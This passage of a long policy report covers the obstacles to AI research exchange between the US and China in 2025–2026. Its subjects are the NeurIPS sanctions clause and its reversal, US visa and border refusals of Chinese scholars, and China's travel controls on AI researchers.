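Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision are all on the Treasury's military-industrial list, whose official name begins with "Non-SDN". An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article wrongly places them on the SDN list. If that were correct, the rewritten rule would still have shut out some of China's largest technology companies, and the apology would have changed little. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* also places Huawei and SMIC on the military-industrial list rather than the SDN list, and argues that the original clause treated the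 two Treasury lists as one.

It is harder to tell whom the first version covered, because sources disagree about which database it linked to. WIRED describes a database that included the Entity List, while The Transmitter and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* identify it as the search tool of the Treasury's sanctions office. That tool searches the Treasury's own lists, and the Entity List belongs to the Commerce Department. BAAI would therefore probably not have appeared in it, nor would Harbin Institute of Technology or Beihang University, two leading Chinese universities on the Entity List. But the clause also mentioned "trade restrictions", so a cautious NeurIPS official or a worried author could have read it as covering these institutions.

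| Organisations | Relevant US list | Barred by the rule of 23 March? | Barred by the rule of 27 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision | Treasury's military-industrial list | Yes | No |
| BAAI, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University | Commerce Department's Entity List | Unclear | No |
| Tencent | Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Unclear, though WIRED counted it as affected | No |
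| People and organisations on the SDN list | Treasury's SDN list | Yes | Yes |

The SDN list includes some Chinese organisations, such as Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company that the Treasury added in January 2025 and accused of supporting hackers. According to WIRED, the list is used mainly for terrorist groups and criminal organisations. Few AI safety researchers are likely to work for anyone on it, but the conference has to decide how close a connection counts as "affiliated with".

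### Chinese submissions after the apology

CAST did not lift its measures after the apology. The Wire China reported in April that CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements, and CAST is not known to have changed its position since.

Researchers had only a little over five weeks after the apology to decide whether to take part. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers. A former area chair in China told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they feared that universities or funders would consider it "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. Another researcher at a Chinese university had not decided, partly because the co-authors worked in different regions and for different kinds of employer. A boycott is especially awkward for such teams, since one author who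 cannot risk taking part may hold back a paper that everyone else wants to submit.

NeurIPS told authors its decisions on 24 September, but there is no public count yet of accepted papers from Chinese institutions. Their share in 2025, before the dispute, is also uncertain. The main programme that year received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted about a quarter of them, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* estimates that institutions in mainland China produced 12% to 15% of accepted papers. This looks low, because Tsinghua alone appeared on 390 papers, equal to about 7% of that year's main programme. An analysis by AI World, which maps the AI industry, found that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the 2025 conference. The Economist estimated that about half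 of the papers came from researchers with a Chinese academic background, but it included people who had studied in China and now worked abroad.

A fair comparison would have to count both years the same way and allow for the growth in Chinese institutions' share before the dispute. Even if that share was the same in 2026 as in 2025, the boycott might still have kept some papers away.

Acceptance figures from ICLR 2026 cannot settle the matter, because ICLR reviewed the papers the previous autumn and announced its decisions in January, two months before NeurIPS published its handbook. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions* notes that more than half of the accepted papers came from mainland China and Hong Kong, and takes this as a sign that political tension had not deterred Chinese researchers much.

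### A legal error or a lasting loss of trust

The organisers' explanation of the link is plausible. No law required them to reject papers from Huawei or SenseTime, and the conference would have lost authors, reviewers and sponsors by doing so. They corrected the rule within four days, well before the submission deadline. Researchers from mainland China also kept posts in the organisation. Yisen Wang of Peking University is one of the tutorial chairs, and a researcher from the Chinese company Ant Group is one of the chairs of the evaluations and datasets track, which publishes new tests of AI models. On this reading, a lawyer or administrator linked to the wrong web page, and Chinese researchers lost nothing they had in 2025.

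The mistaken link explains only part of the dispute. Someone also decided to add a clause on sanctions, and the organisers defended it before withdrawing part of it. They still describe peer review as a service that the law forbids them to provide to anyone on the SDN list. They have also been careless with the details since then. The eligibility page wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, and the current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) has only a link to "U.S. State Department Guidelines" in place of the clause.

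Chinese researchers have reason to think the correction might not last. In 2019 the US government stated that its export rules did not cover peer review, but in 2026 the Treasury issued no such statement. NeurIPS only changed its own view of what the law required, and a new legal adviser or tougher enforcement could change that view again. Yasser Roudi, a physicist and neuroscientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers should say whether they had asked the Treasury for an exemption. A written exemption would give authors more security than the foundation's own reading of the law.

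Another conference, ICLR, added to the worry on 18 April, when its programme chairs withdrew a paper on computer-aided design, citing sanctions. They had accepted it for a talk in January. Four of the five reviewers had scored it 8 and the other 6, according to besthub.dev's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*. After that, researchers with possible links to a sanctioned institution could not be sure of presenting a paper even after a conference had accepted it.

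Chinese science bodies also began to plan for greater independence. A scientist involved in one Chinese AI conference told The Wire China that, in the weeks after the dispute, CAST and others asked the organisers of such conferences how the events could become more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." Paul Triolo, a consultant on US-China relations, called the episode a "potential watershed moment".

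Both readings can be true, because an honest mistake can still damage trust. The evidence of damage is strong for spring 2026, when CAST kept its measures in place and researchers were deciding to stay away, but much weaker for the months since. The accounts of people staying away come from a few scientists, two of them anonymous, who spoke before the deadline, when they or their colleagues could still change their minds.

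The dispute also showed that Chinese researchers had some influence over the conference. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes the speed of the reversal to their large share of papers and reviewing, but also mentions criticism from researchers elsewhere. Chinese researchers have much less say in running the foundation, whose public list of board members in 2025 included nobody from an institution in mainland China.

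### Three sites and 102 workshops

NeurIPS 2026 is due to run in Sydney from 6 to 12 December. Smaller satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris will run from 9 to 13 December. The conference has never used three sites before, according to NeurIPS (2026). It lists six invited speakers in Sydney, four in Paris and three in Atlanta.

Holding the main meeting in Australia does not free the organisers from American sanctions law, because the foundation is an American organisation and must reject the same authors for Sydney as for Atlanta. Some researchers therefore suggested in March that the foundation should move abroad. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called the original rule "pointless and self-destructive" and thought leaving the United States would solve many of the conference's problems.

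The 102 workshops will take place in the last days of the conference. NeurIPS assigned 48 to Sydney, 28 to Paris and 26 to Atlanta, and gave nearly all the organisers the site they preferred. Judging by their titles, these are the workshops closest to safety evaluation:

| Site and dates | Planned workshops |
|---|---|
| Sydney, 11–12 December | Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond; Who Verifies the Agents?; Interpreting Agent Behavior |
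| Paris, 12–13 December | Foundations of Language Model Security; Grounded User Simulation for Model Evaluation and Training |
| Atlanta, 12–13 December | Can We Trust the Judge?; Evaluation of Interactive Agents; Child Safety in AI |

None of the 102 titles mentions biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, so evaluators who work on those dangers will have to present their results at workshops with a broader subject, such as agents or the reliability of tests. These subjects still matter to them. "Can We Trust the Judge?", for example, is about making evaluations of language models reliable, and a small grading error can move a model across a threshold. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a dangerous task and the grader wrongly passes 5% of the failures, the reported success rate is 14.5%, because 5% of the remaining 90% adds 4.5 points. A laboratory with an early-warning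 indicator at 12% would raise a false alarm.

CAST's two measures affect workshops differently from the main programme. Workshop papers are usually non-archival, so researchers lose little if CAST does not count them. Losing travel money matters more, because it can keep researchers from attending the poster sessions.

The division into three sites will also separate people who work on the same problems. Evaluators at the Trustworthy AI Evaluation workshop in Sydney will not meet researchers at the workshop on interactive agents in Atlanta. Chinese researchers will need an American visa for the Atlanta workshop but not for those in Sydney and Paris.

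## US visa refusals and border refusals

A Chinese researcher whose paper is accepted by a conference in the United States may still be unable to enter the country. A consulate may refuse the visa or decide too late, the State Department may revoke a visa it has already issued, and border officers may turn away a traveller with a valid visa. No publicly documented case involves a person known to work on AI safety evaluation. Most of the evidence is about scientists in general, so it shows that evaluation researchers could face these problems but not how often they do.

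### The rules on visas and entry

Someone visiting the US only for a conference normally applies for a visitor visa and has to convince a consular officer that they will go home afterwards. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2025* suggests bringing a return booking, proof of funds, and evidence of a job, studies or family at home. It also lists incomplete applications as a common reason for past refusals, so some refusals probably have nothing to do with politics.

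The best-known restriction on Chinese researchers covers longer stays. President Trump's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on F or J visas, which are for students and exchange visitors. It applies to those with links to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", meaning efforts to acquire foreign technology and use it to strengthen the Chinese armed forces. Past links count, including having studied at such an organisation. The ban has no end date.

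The ban exempts permanent residents, spouses of American citizens, and people in fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion. The State Department lists AI as a field that would contribute, according to the immigration law site Law and Border. The government has not published a list of exempt fields, so a student who wants to test models for dishonesty, for example, cannot look up whether the exemption applies.

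The proclamation covers only F and J visas, so it does not directly bar anyone from attending a conference on a visitor visa. It affects conferences mostly indirectly, by keeping some people from becoming students or postdocs in the United States, where they could attend American meetings without a new visa, and by giving those already there a reason not to leave.

#### Delays

Even a successful visa application can take too long for the researcher to attend. *Struggling to Connect* (2026), a study of networking among software engineering researchers, notes that visa processing sometimes takes more than 200 days, while conferences usually announce acceptances only a few months ahead. The study does not single out Chinese applicants.

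NeurIPS told authors on 24 September 2026 whether their papers had been accepted, 76 days before its Atlanta meeting was due to open. An author whose visa took 200 days would have had to apply by 23 May, less than three weeks after the paper deadline, and without an invitation letter. NeurIPS issues these letters only to people who have bought an in-person registration. General registration for Atlanta opened on 3 September, 97 days before the meeting (NeurIPS 2026).

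Workshop authors have even less time, and NeurIPS, like ICML, urged them to apply for visas before they knew whether their papers had been accepted. Announcing a meeting early does not solve the problem by itself. The organisers of a 2025 astronomy meeting announced it several months ahead, but most participants waited to hear whether they would be presenting. They found out roughly two months before the meeting, and almost all who needed visas failed to get them in time, according to *One Attempt at Building an Inclusive & Accessible Hybrid Astronomy Conference* (2026).

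#### Revocations and refusals at the airport

The 2020 proclamation also told the secretary of state to consider revoking the visas of people already in the country who met its criteria. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a broader policy of revoking the visas of Chinese students who were connected with the Communist Party or studying in critical fields, according to NTD's *20 Chinese Scholars Denied US Entry at Seattle Airport* (2026). This policy covered students in critical fields even if they had no link to the military.

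A valid visa only lets a traveller ask to enter the US. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, decides at the airport whether to admit them, and the State Department's earlier approval does not bind it. Officers can send a traveller to "secondary inspection", which means longer questioning and sometimes a search of phones and laptops. The immigration lawyer Cetin, in *Valid Visa, Denied Entry*, distinguishes cancellation of the visa, withdrawal of the request to enter, and expedited removal. Expedited removal is a formal deportation order that normally brings a five-year ban, so a traveller who can withdraw and fly home has a better chance of attending a later conference.

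Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a separate agency that detains people inside the country. It began detaining more people at airports in the summer of 2026, especially those it said had overstayed their visas, according to Tang (2026) in *Chinese neuroscientist at Princeton is held by ICE after detention*.

### The Seattle case

On 16 April 2026, China's foreign ministry said that CBP officers at Seattle's airport had recently subjected about 20 Chinese scholars to "unreasonable questioning" and refused them entry. The ministry's notice, reported in The Standard's *China issues US safety alert for citizens citing malicious questioning* (2026), said the scholars had valid US visas and were travelling to an academic conference. It also said that officers at the airport had repeatedly harassed Chinese scholars, and it advised citizens to enter the US elsewhere.

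None of the main reports includes a public explanation from the United States. The Associated Press asked CBP for comment for *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport* (2026). NTD also asked, but had received no answer by the time it published. The Port of Seattle, which runs the airport, said CBP alone controls the entry of international passengers, according to a local news report carried by Ubirata Online. Gary Locke, a former American ambassador to China, called the refusals "very puzzling" because the State Department had already approved the visitors.

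The number of scholars, the validity of their visas and the officers' behaviour therefore rest on the Chinese government's account. News reports repeat its notice without independently confirming it. The notice was specific enough for CBP to dispute, but CBP is not known to have done so.

Nobody has publicly identified the conference. Caixin's commentary *The Absurd Reality of Rejecting Foreign Scholars at the Border* (2026) lists several held that season, on integrated circuits and science teaching in Seattle and on cancer research in San Diego, but none on AI safety. If the scholars held visitor visas, as conference attendees usually do, Proclamation 10043 would not explain the refusals either.

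Caixin's commentary also mentions speculation about Markwayne Mullin, the new homeland security secretary, who had threatened to withdraw customs officers from airports in cities, including Seattle, that limit their help with immigration enforcement. This is a weak explanation, because withdrawing officers would affect every foreign arrival, while the officers here turned back a particular group. Local strictness may still have contributed. On 7 April, officers at the same airport detained a University of Washington doctoral candidate returning from Kenya with his 13-year-old son, and deported both within hours.

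China had made similar complaints before. In January 2024 its ambassador, Xie Feng, said that American officers had refused entry to dozens of Chinese students with valid visas, as the Associated Press reported in *China's ambassador to the U.S. accuses immigration officers of harassing Chinese students* (2024). On 5 November 2026 the Chinese consulate in Los Angeles warned that officers at Honolulu's airport had searched travellers' devices, revoked their visas, and held them in a federal detention centre until they could be deported. Global Times' *Chinese consulate warns Chinese nationals of arbitrary questioning, detention risks* (2026) gives no number of travellers and does not identify any of them as researchers.

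### Reported cases and attendance figures

These are the main cases that news reports describe in any detail:

| Date | Researcher | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Researcher at the US National Cancer Institute | Lost visa at a Washington airport after questions about ties to the Chinese military |
| December 2023 | Doctoral candidate at Yale | Lost visa at the same airport after eight hours in custody |
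| September 2025 | Philosophy student | Deported from Houston with a five-year ban |
| January 2026 | Scientist working at Meta | Lost visa on returning to the United States |
| April 2026 | About 20 scholars in unknown fields | Refused entry at Seattle |
| November 2026 | Neuroscience doctoral student at Princeton | Detained at a Washington airport after a conference |

NTD describes the 2023 and 2025 cases. In the Houston case, officers found from the student's phone that he belonged to group chats linked to a Chinese students' association, which the State Department considers to be under Communist Party control. The Meta case is the closest of these to AI. Qi (2026) reports it in *U.S. Visa Vetting Policy Threatens Academic Exchanges*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, but does not name the scientist or say what he worked on.

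The Princeton student, Eva Yi Xie, was flying back to New Jersey from a conference in Washington when ICE detained her. The government says she overstayed a temporary visa in 2016 and had no permission to study. Her lawyer says she came with her family at 14, has a pending asylum claim, and may live, work and study in the country while it is decided. The case shows that even a domestic flight to a conference can be risky for a researcher whose immigration status is contested.

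Chinese AI safety specialists have still been able to visit. Concordia AI's delegation, for instance, met OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026. Some refusals may have gone unreported, because researchers who expect to apply for another visa have good reason to keep quiet. Physics Today's *Conference organizers, potential participants fault US policies for falling attendance* (2025) quotes several scientists who asked for anonymity to avoid drawing attention to themselves or their institutions.

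Nobody appears to have published a refusal rate for Chinese researchers invited to American conferences, or a survey of how many received their visas late. The closest figure is from the journal *Science*, cited by NTD, which counted more than a dozen Chinese doctoral students at major research institutions whom border officers had refused re-entry since late 2023. The risk per trip can't be calculated without knowing how many students travelled.

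Physics Today found no overall statistics on conference attendance in mid-2025, though some meetings reported falls of roughly 20% to 30%. Attendance at the Society for Neuroscience's meeting fell by 6%, from 22,359 in 2024 to 21,093 in 2025, and the number of countries represented fell from 88 to 73, according to Nature's *Scientists skip key US meetings*. Visas were only one possible cause. Research budgets were also shrinking, some foreigners stayed away in protest, and the US government restricted travel by its own scientists. That restriction alone led about 29 speakers to cancel at one biophysics meeting.

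Some comparisons exaggerate the effect of visas. Qi reports that the share of foreign participants at a congress on blood clotting fell from 75% in earlier years to 55% in Washington in 2025, and that Canadian attendance was 55% lower than in 2023. But the 2023 congress was in Montreal, so Canadian attendance would probably have fallen wherever the 2025 congress was held.

The large AI conferences kept growing. NeurIPS drew about 25,000 people in 2025, and Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among its authors, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou had booths at the conference in San Diego. Chinese researchers were not shut out as a group, but these figures don't show how many authors failed to get a visa.

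### Second sites, foreign venues and remote attendance

In 2025, NeurIPS added a site in Mexico City, citing "skyrocketing attendance" and the difficulty some people had getting visas when the conference met in only one place (NeurIPS, 2025). It gave priority to authors who could not travel to San Diego.

The second site, in Mexico City, had room for about 500 people, or 2% of the conference's total attendance. NeurIPS's *Mexico City Satellite Conference* (2025) lists eight workshops and about 240 posters, while the whole conference had accepted 5,290 papers. Participants in Mexico City could watch the main talks from San Diego by video but could not question authors at the posters there. Chinese citizens ordinarily need a visa for Mexico too, so the site helped them only if that visa was easier to get than a US one.

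European researchers held a separate meeting, EurIPS, in Copenhagen at the same time. Mulcrone's *How 3 Different Meetings Outmaneuvered Shifting Political Winds* quotes one organiser, Søren Hauberg, as saying it was for people who felt "intellectually homeless this year".

ICML 2026 took place in Seoul, but its organisers do not give US visas as the reason on their registration, visa or future-meetings pages. The conference met in Vienna in 2024 and Vancouver in 2025, and ICML's *Future Meetings* page lists South America for 2027 and the eastern United States for 2028. This looks more like ordinary rotation than a decision to avoid US borders. Conference organisers often book venues years in advance, so ICML may have chosen Seoul before the 2025 restrictions.

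Researchers can also face visa problems when conferences are held outside the United States. Some applicants for a Korean visa may need a business registration certificate from their host, but ICML could not supply one because it is an American nonprofit without a Korean sponsor. Some researchers were still waiting for Canadian visas days before NeurIPS opened in Montreal in 2018, according to The Logic's *Researchers still waiting on visas*. IJCAI, another large AI conference, met in Montreal in 2025 and added a satellite meeting in Guangzhou for authors who had trouble getting Canadian visas.

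Moving a meeting abroad can also exclude Chinese researchers who live in the United States. A Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley can take a domestic flight to a meeting in San Diego, but has to go through American border control to return from one in Seoul. One Chinese assistant professor at a large American university cancelled a talk in Finland for this reason, according to Physics Today. Many other Chinese researchers could face the same choice. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 who were at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019, and 87 were still in the United States in 2025. Those who have since become permanent residents or citizens face less risk at the border.

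A conference with several sites can therefore accommodate more people than one with a single site, provided that authors get the site they need. For its three-site meeting in 2026, NeurIPS asked authors which site they preferred but did not guarantee their first choice. If a site filled up, NeurIPS would allocate places partly at random, taking "necessity and preference" into account. A Chinese author who asked for Sydney could be given a place in Atlanta, and the guaranteed registration would be valid only there.

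Other organisers have tried to help people enter the United States. Before the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, its organising committee offered letters to show at consulates, encouraged early applications, and promised to make participation possible "one way or another" for everyone who registered. It was also ready to appeal to consulates if they refused speakers, according to the Simons Foundation's *Celebrating Mathematics* (2025). More than 2,000 mathematicians nevertheless signed a letter asking to move the congress out of the country, Qi reports. NeurIPS promises less, telling attendees in *Visa Information 2026* that host governments alone decide on visas and entry and that each attendee is responsible for meeting the requirements.

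Researchers who attend remotely can still publish and present their results, but they miss the conversations at the posters. ICML (2026) let authors publish without travelling as long as someone bought a virtual registration for the paper, and it did not limit the number of virtual places. Few people attend this way. According to the ICML (2026) fact sheet, 2,210 people attended remotely in 2022 and 2,333 had registered to attend remotely when the 2026 Seoul meeting opened, while in-person attendance rose from 4,893 to 20,456.

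### Security and open research

The US government argues that China uses some students and researchers to acquire technology for its armed forces. Proclamation 10043 calls them "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property" and lists postgraduates and postdocs as a particular concern. In a June 2025 proclamation aimed at Harvard (Federal Register, 2025), Trump cited a congressional investigation that found Harvard researchers had worked with people in China on research that could help modernise the Chinese military.

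These arguments are about people who spend months or years in an American laboratory, where they can see unpublished data, software and equipment. Visitors to an open conference see much less. NeurIPS and ICML publish their papers, so anyone in Beijing can read them whether or not the United States admits the author. Refusing a Chinese author entry may even deprive Americans of information, since they lose the chance to ask how a Chinese laboratory tested its models.

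However, people at conferences also discuss unfinished, unpublished work, and companies recruit there. Evaluators may know secret test questions or ways to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, and could reveal them in conversation. But American evaluators can withhold this information without the government keeping visitors out of the country. Security is therefore a better reason to limit what happens at a laboratory visit or a closed-door dialogue than to turn people away from a public poster session. The government may have intelligence about a particular traveller that would justify a refusal, but it has given no such reason in the Seattle case.

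Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what share of Chinese researchers engage in economic espionage, but that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and whatever some of them might steal is unlikely to match that contribution. His figures cover people who work in the United States, so they support admitting students and employees more directly than admitting visitors for three days.

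### Students and junior researchers

Visa rules are hardest on researchers early in their careers. *The Future of Software Engineering Conferences* (2026) points out that many students and other junior researchers are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the country where they work, which makes applying for visas harder. They also have less evidence to support an application. For its Sydney conference, NeurIPS advised applicants to include evidence of previous foreign travel and attendance at similar events, which a student going to a first conference does not have.

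A professor who cannot travel may already know colleagues abroad and can arrange a call. Students depend more on conferences to meet people outside their laboratory. Lynmarie Thompson, president of the Biophysical Society, told Physics Today that young scientists go to conferences to see other approaches, get comments on their work and form collaborations.

A student who is refused a visa may be the person who knows the most about a safety evaluation. Senior authors often choose the question and secure the funding, while junior authors run the model, read its logs and decide which failures to count. NeurIPS guarantees a place to one designated author per accepted paper. If the student who ran the experiments cannot get a visa and a supervisor presents the poster instead, the supervisor may explain the result well but the experimental settings less well.

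Some students no longer apply to American universities. A computer science professor at a leading public university told The Wire China, for *The AI Science Separation* (2026), that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. The professor blamed a wider chilling effect, and American scientists say visa restrictions and the China Initiative both contributed to it. The initiative, a programme against economic espionage begun under the first Trump administration, ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Students who never apply are not counted in visa refusals, and they do not work in the American laboratories where many researchers make the contacts they later keep up at conferences.

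## Chinese travel controls and American reluctance to visit China

Some Chinese AI researchers cannot attend meetings abroad, even when the host country will admit them, because their government restricts their travel. In early 2025 the authorities were telling leading researchers to stay away from the United States. By mid-2026 some researchers at private companies needed permission for any trip abroad. Most of the evidence comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Americans can visit China more freely, but the risk of detention there and the fear of suspicion at home deter some of them.

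### From advice to approval

At the start of March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, though they had not banned travel outright. Executives who chose to travel had to report their plans before leaving and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met, according to a Reuters summary in The Korea Times, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. In 2024, the founder of one large AI start-up cancelled a US trip on instructions from Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the February 2025 Paris summit, though Reuters gives no reason.

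Some DeepSeek employees lost control of their passports at about the same time. These controls began in 2025, although The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, places their start "earlier this year". The same article also dates them to March, shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out in January 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* covered the story on 22 March 2025, citing the technology news site The Information.

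It is less clear who gave the order. The Asia Business Daily attributes the confiscation first to the government and then to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. NDTV reports that High-Flyer held the passports of key staff, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. The Decoder considered the source of the restrictions unconfirmed. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, and nobody has published how many gave up their passports.

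A year later, Chinese authorities barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving the country while officials investigated Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company, the Financial Times reported. They did so even though Manus, an AI company that began in China, had moved to Singapore. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese trade-control centre, dates the reports of a ban on the chief executive to March 2026. In April the government told Meta to undo the purchase, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026).

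The largest change became public on 26 May 2026, when Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that government agencies had begun telling some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before travelling abroad. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their trips but did not always need permission. Officials chose people by how important they thought they were to the country, not just by rank or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people this covered or which jobs might be added later.

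Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. Some later accounts went further. The Next Web wrote that top researchers at other private companies also had to surrender their passports, but Bloomberg mentioned only that they needed approval.

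On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. 黃's Taiwanese summary of the report, *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), notes that the requirement is not a complete ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement. Officials planned to add more people over time, according to another summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

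### How the controls work

China now uses several kinds of control, with different effects on a trip:

| Control | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The traveller reports plans beforehand and may have to brief the authorities afterwards | Unnamed sources |
| Passport custody | The employer holds the passport and decides when to release it | News reports about DeepSeek; established practice at state-owned companies |
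| Prior approval | The authorities must agree before the person travels abroad | Unnamed sources |
| Exit ban | Border officers stop the person from leaving | Published law and regulations |

Of these controls, only exit bans are a matter of public law. Premier Li Qiang signed a new regulation on leaving and entering the country that took effect on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments ban a citizen from leaving if that person has broken the rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit on these bans. The authorities must give the person written reasons and explain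 how to challenge the decision, but they can withhold notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might not learn of a ban until reaching the airport.

Lawyers and trade specialists disagree on how broadly the article applies. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, argue that the authorities must point to a violation and cannot stop people merely because of their job or employer. CISTEC thinks the article gives a clear legal basis for a ban whenever someone may threaten national security, even if they have not broken export-control law. The wording on technology favours the narrower reading, because it requires both a violation and a possible danger. However, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026) that such terms "can be vaguely defined and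 easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn only from actual cases how China uses the rules.

On the narrower reading, the regulation does not explain the approvals Bloomberg described. Officials were demanding approval months before the regulation took effect, and from people they considered important, whether or not those people had broken any rule. Song and Guan also say the regulation does not create a completely new system of exit approval. Researchers therefore have no published list to check whether they need approval, and Bloomberg did not identify a way to appeal a refusal.

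The regulation could still affect what researchers say at a conference. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether conversations, portable devices or remote access might count as sending controlled technology abroad. They list AI researchers among those who need particular attention, and recommend that companies keep written records and set clear limits on what a traveller may disclose. A researcher can prepare a talk within such limits, but keeping to them is much harder when a visitor to their poster unexpectedly asks about a failed test or an unpublished prompt.

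Under another part of Article 4, citizens who commit unlawful acts overseas that endanger national security may be barred from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, notes that embassies can verify what a person did before a provincial government decides on the ban. Nobody has reported a ban on an evaluator for something said at a safety meeting, but a cautious speaker might still leave out anything risky.

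Separate rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, restrict sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging foreign training in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. An ordinary conference talk is unlikely to fall under these rules, but a company planning to send engineers to a foreign institute for a month to help run a joint test would have more reason to seek legal advice.

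### Leaks, detention and departing staff

News reports give three reasons for the controls. The authorities fear that researchers will reveal confidential information about China's progress in AI. They also fear that another country might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip, which they believe happened when Canada held a Huawei executive at Washington's request during the first Trump administration. And they want to keep valuable staff and technology from going to American companies.

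These reasons support different controls. Fear of detention could justify the 2025 advice against visiting the United States, but not a rule that covers every foreign country. Fear of leaks explains the wider rule better, since a researcher can reveal a secret in any country. The requirement for families looks more like an attempt to stop people from emigrating, because an executive has little need to bring a spouse and children to a three-day conference but usually does when planning to stay abroad.

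Bloomberg pointed out that the controls might lead ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to restrict. Nusca reports that Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, a research centre, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Beijing was tightening its controls when the movement of AI talent to the United States had already fallen by 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web.

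The evaluation results that foreign evaluators want for safety reasons could also help a competitor or an attacker. An official who fears leaks may therefore be unable to tell whether a proposed trip would lead to a useful safety exchange or a leak. Refusing is the easier choice because nobody will blame the official for a missed exchange.

### Who still goes to meetings abroad

If company researchers need permission to travel, academics and institute staff may become China's usual delegates. Attendance records partly fit this idea. The first Singapore exchange, held a few weeks after the first reports of travel restrictions, drew Chinese academics and institute staff but no mainland companies.

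Chinese companies still attended later meetings. Some had booths at NeurIPS in San Diego nine months after the advice to avoid the United States, and several, including Alibaba, joined the second Singapore exchange in May 2026. According to InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the restrictions on private companies started at the beginning of 2026, so some Alibaba researchers probably already needed approval to travel when the company took part. DeepSeek is not on the list for either exchange, perhaps because of its travel controls or a lack of interest.

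China has also for years restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies, according to Bloomberg. Organisations that study models without building them may find it easier to travel. Concordia AI's delegation reached San Francisco in October 2026, a month after the new regulation took effect.

A company can also appear on an attendance list when its most knowledgeable staff are absent. Because officials restrict particular individuals, Alibaba can send a policy specialist or a junior engineer while a senior researcher stays at home. The restricted researchers are likely to know the most about unreleased models. University evaluators mostly test models after release, so they can explain their own methods but not the tests a company ran before launch.

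Reporting requirements also make closed-door dialogues harder, because a Chinese executive who has to tell officials whom they met cannot keep the discussion fully private. American participants who know about the requirement may say less, even if the debriefing is routine.

Organisers cannot avoid these controls by choosing a neutral country. Meeting in Singapore or Seoul spares Chinese researchers an American visa application, but those on the list still need Beijing's permission. Meetings in China are the easiest for them to attend, but then the Americans have to travel.

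### The American travel advisory

The U.S. State Department's *China* (2026), an advisory dated 19 October, puts mainland China at the second of four levels, "exercise increased caution". In mid-2023 the department had told Americans to reconsider travelling there, as Radio Free Asia reported in *US says reconsider China travel due to 'exit bans'* (2023). It later lowered the level, but it has determined that Americans face a serious risk of wrongful detention by the Chinese government and that China is wrongfully detaining some of them now.

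The department also warns of exit bans. Chinese authorities have used them to make people take part in investigations, to settle business disputes, to pressure relatives abroad and to gain leverage over foreign governments. An American may discover a ban only when trying to leave, and may have no way to challenge it in court. Some bans linked to business or civil disputes have lasted for years.

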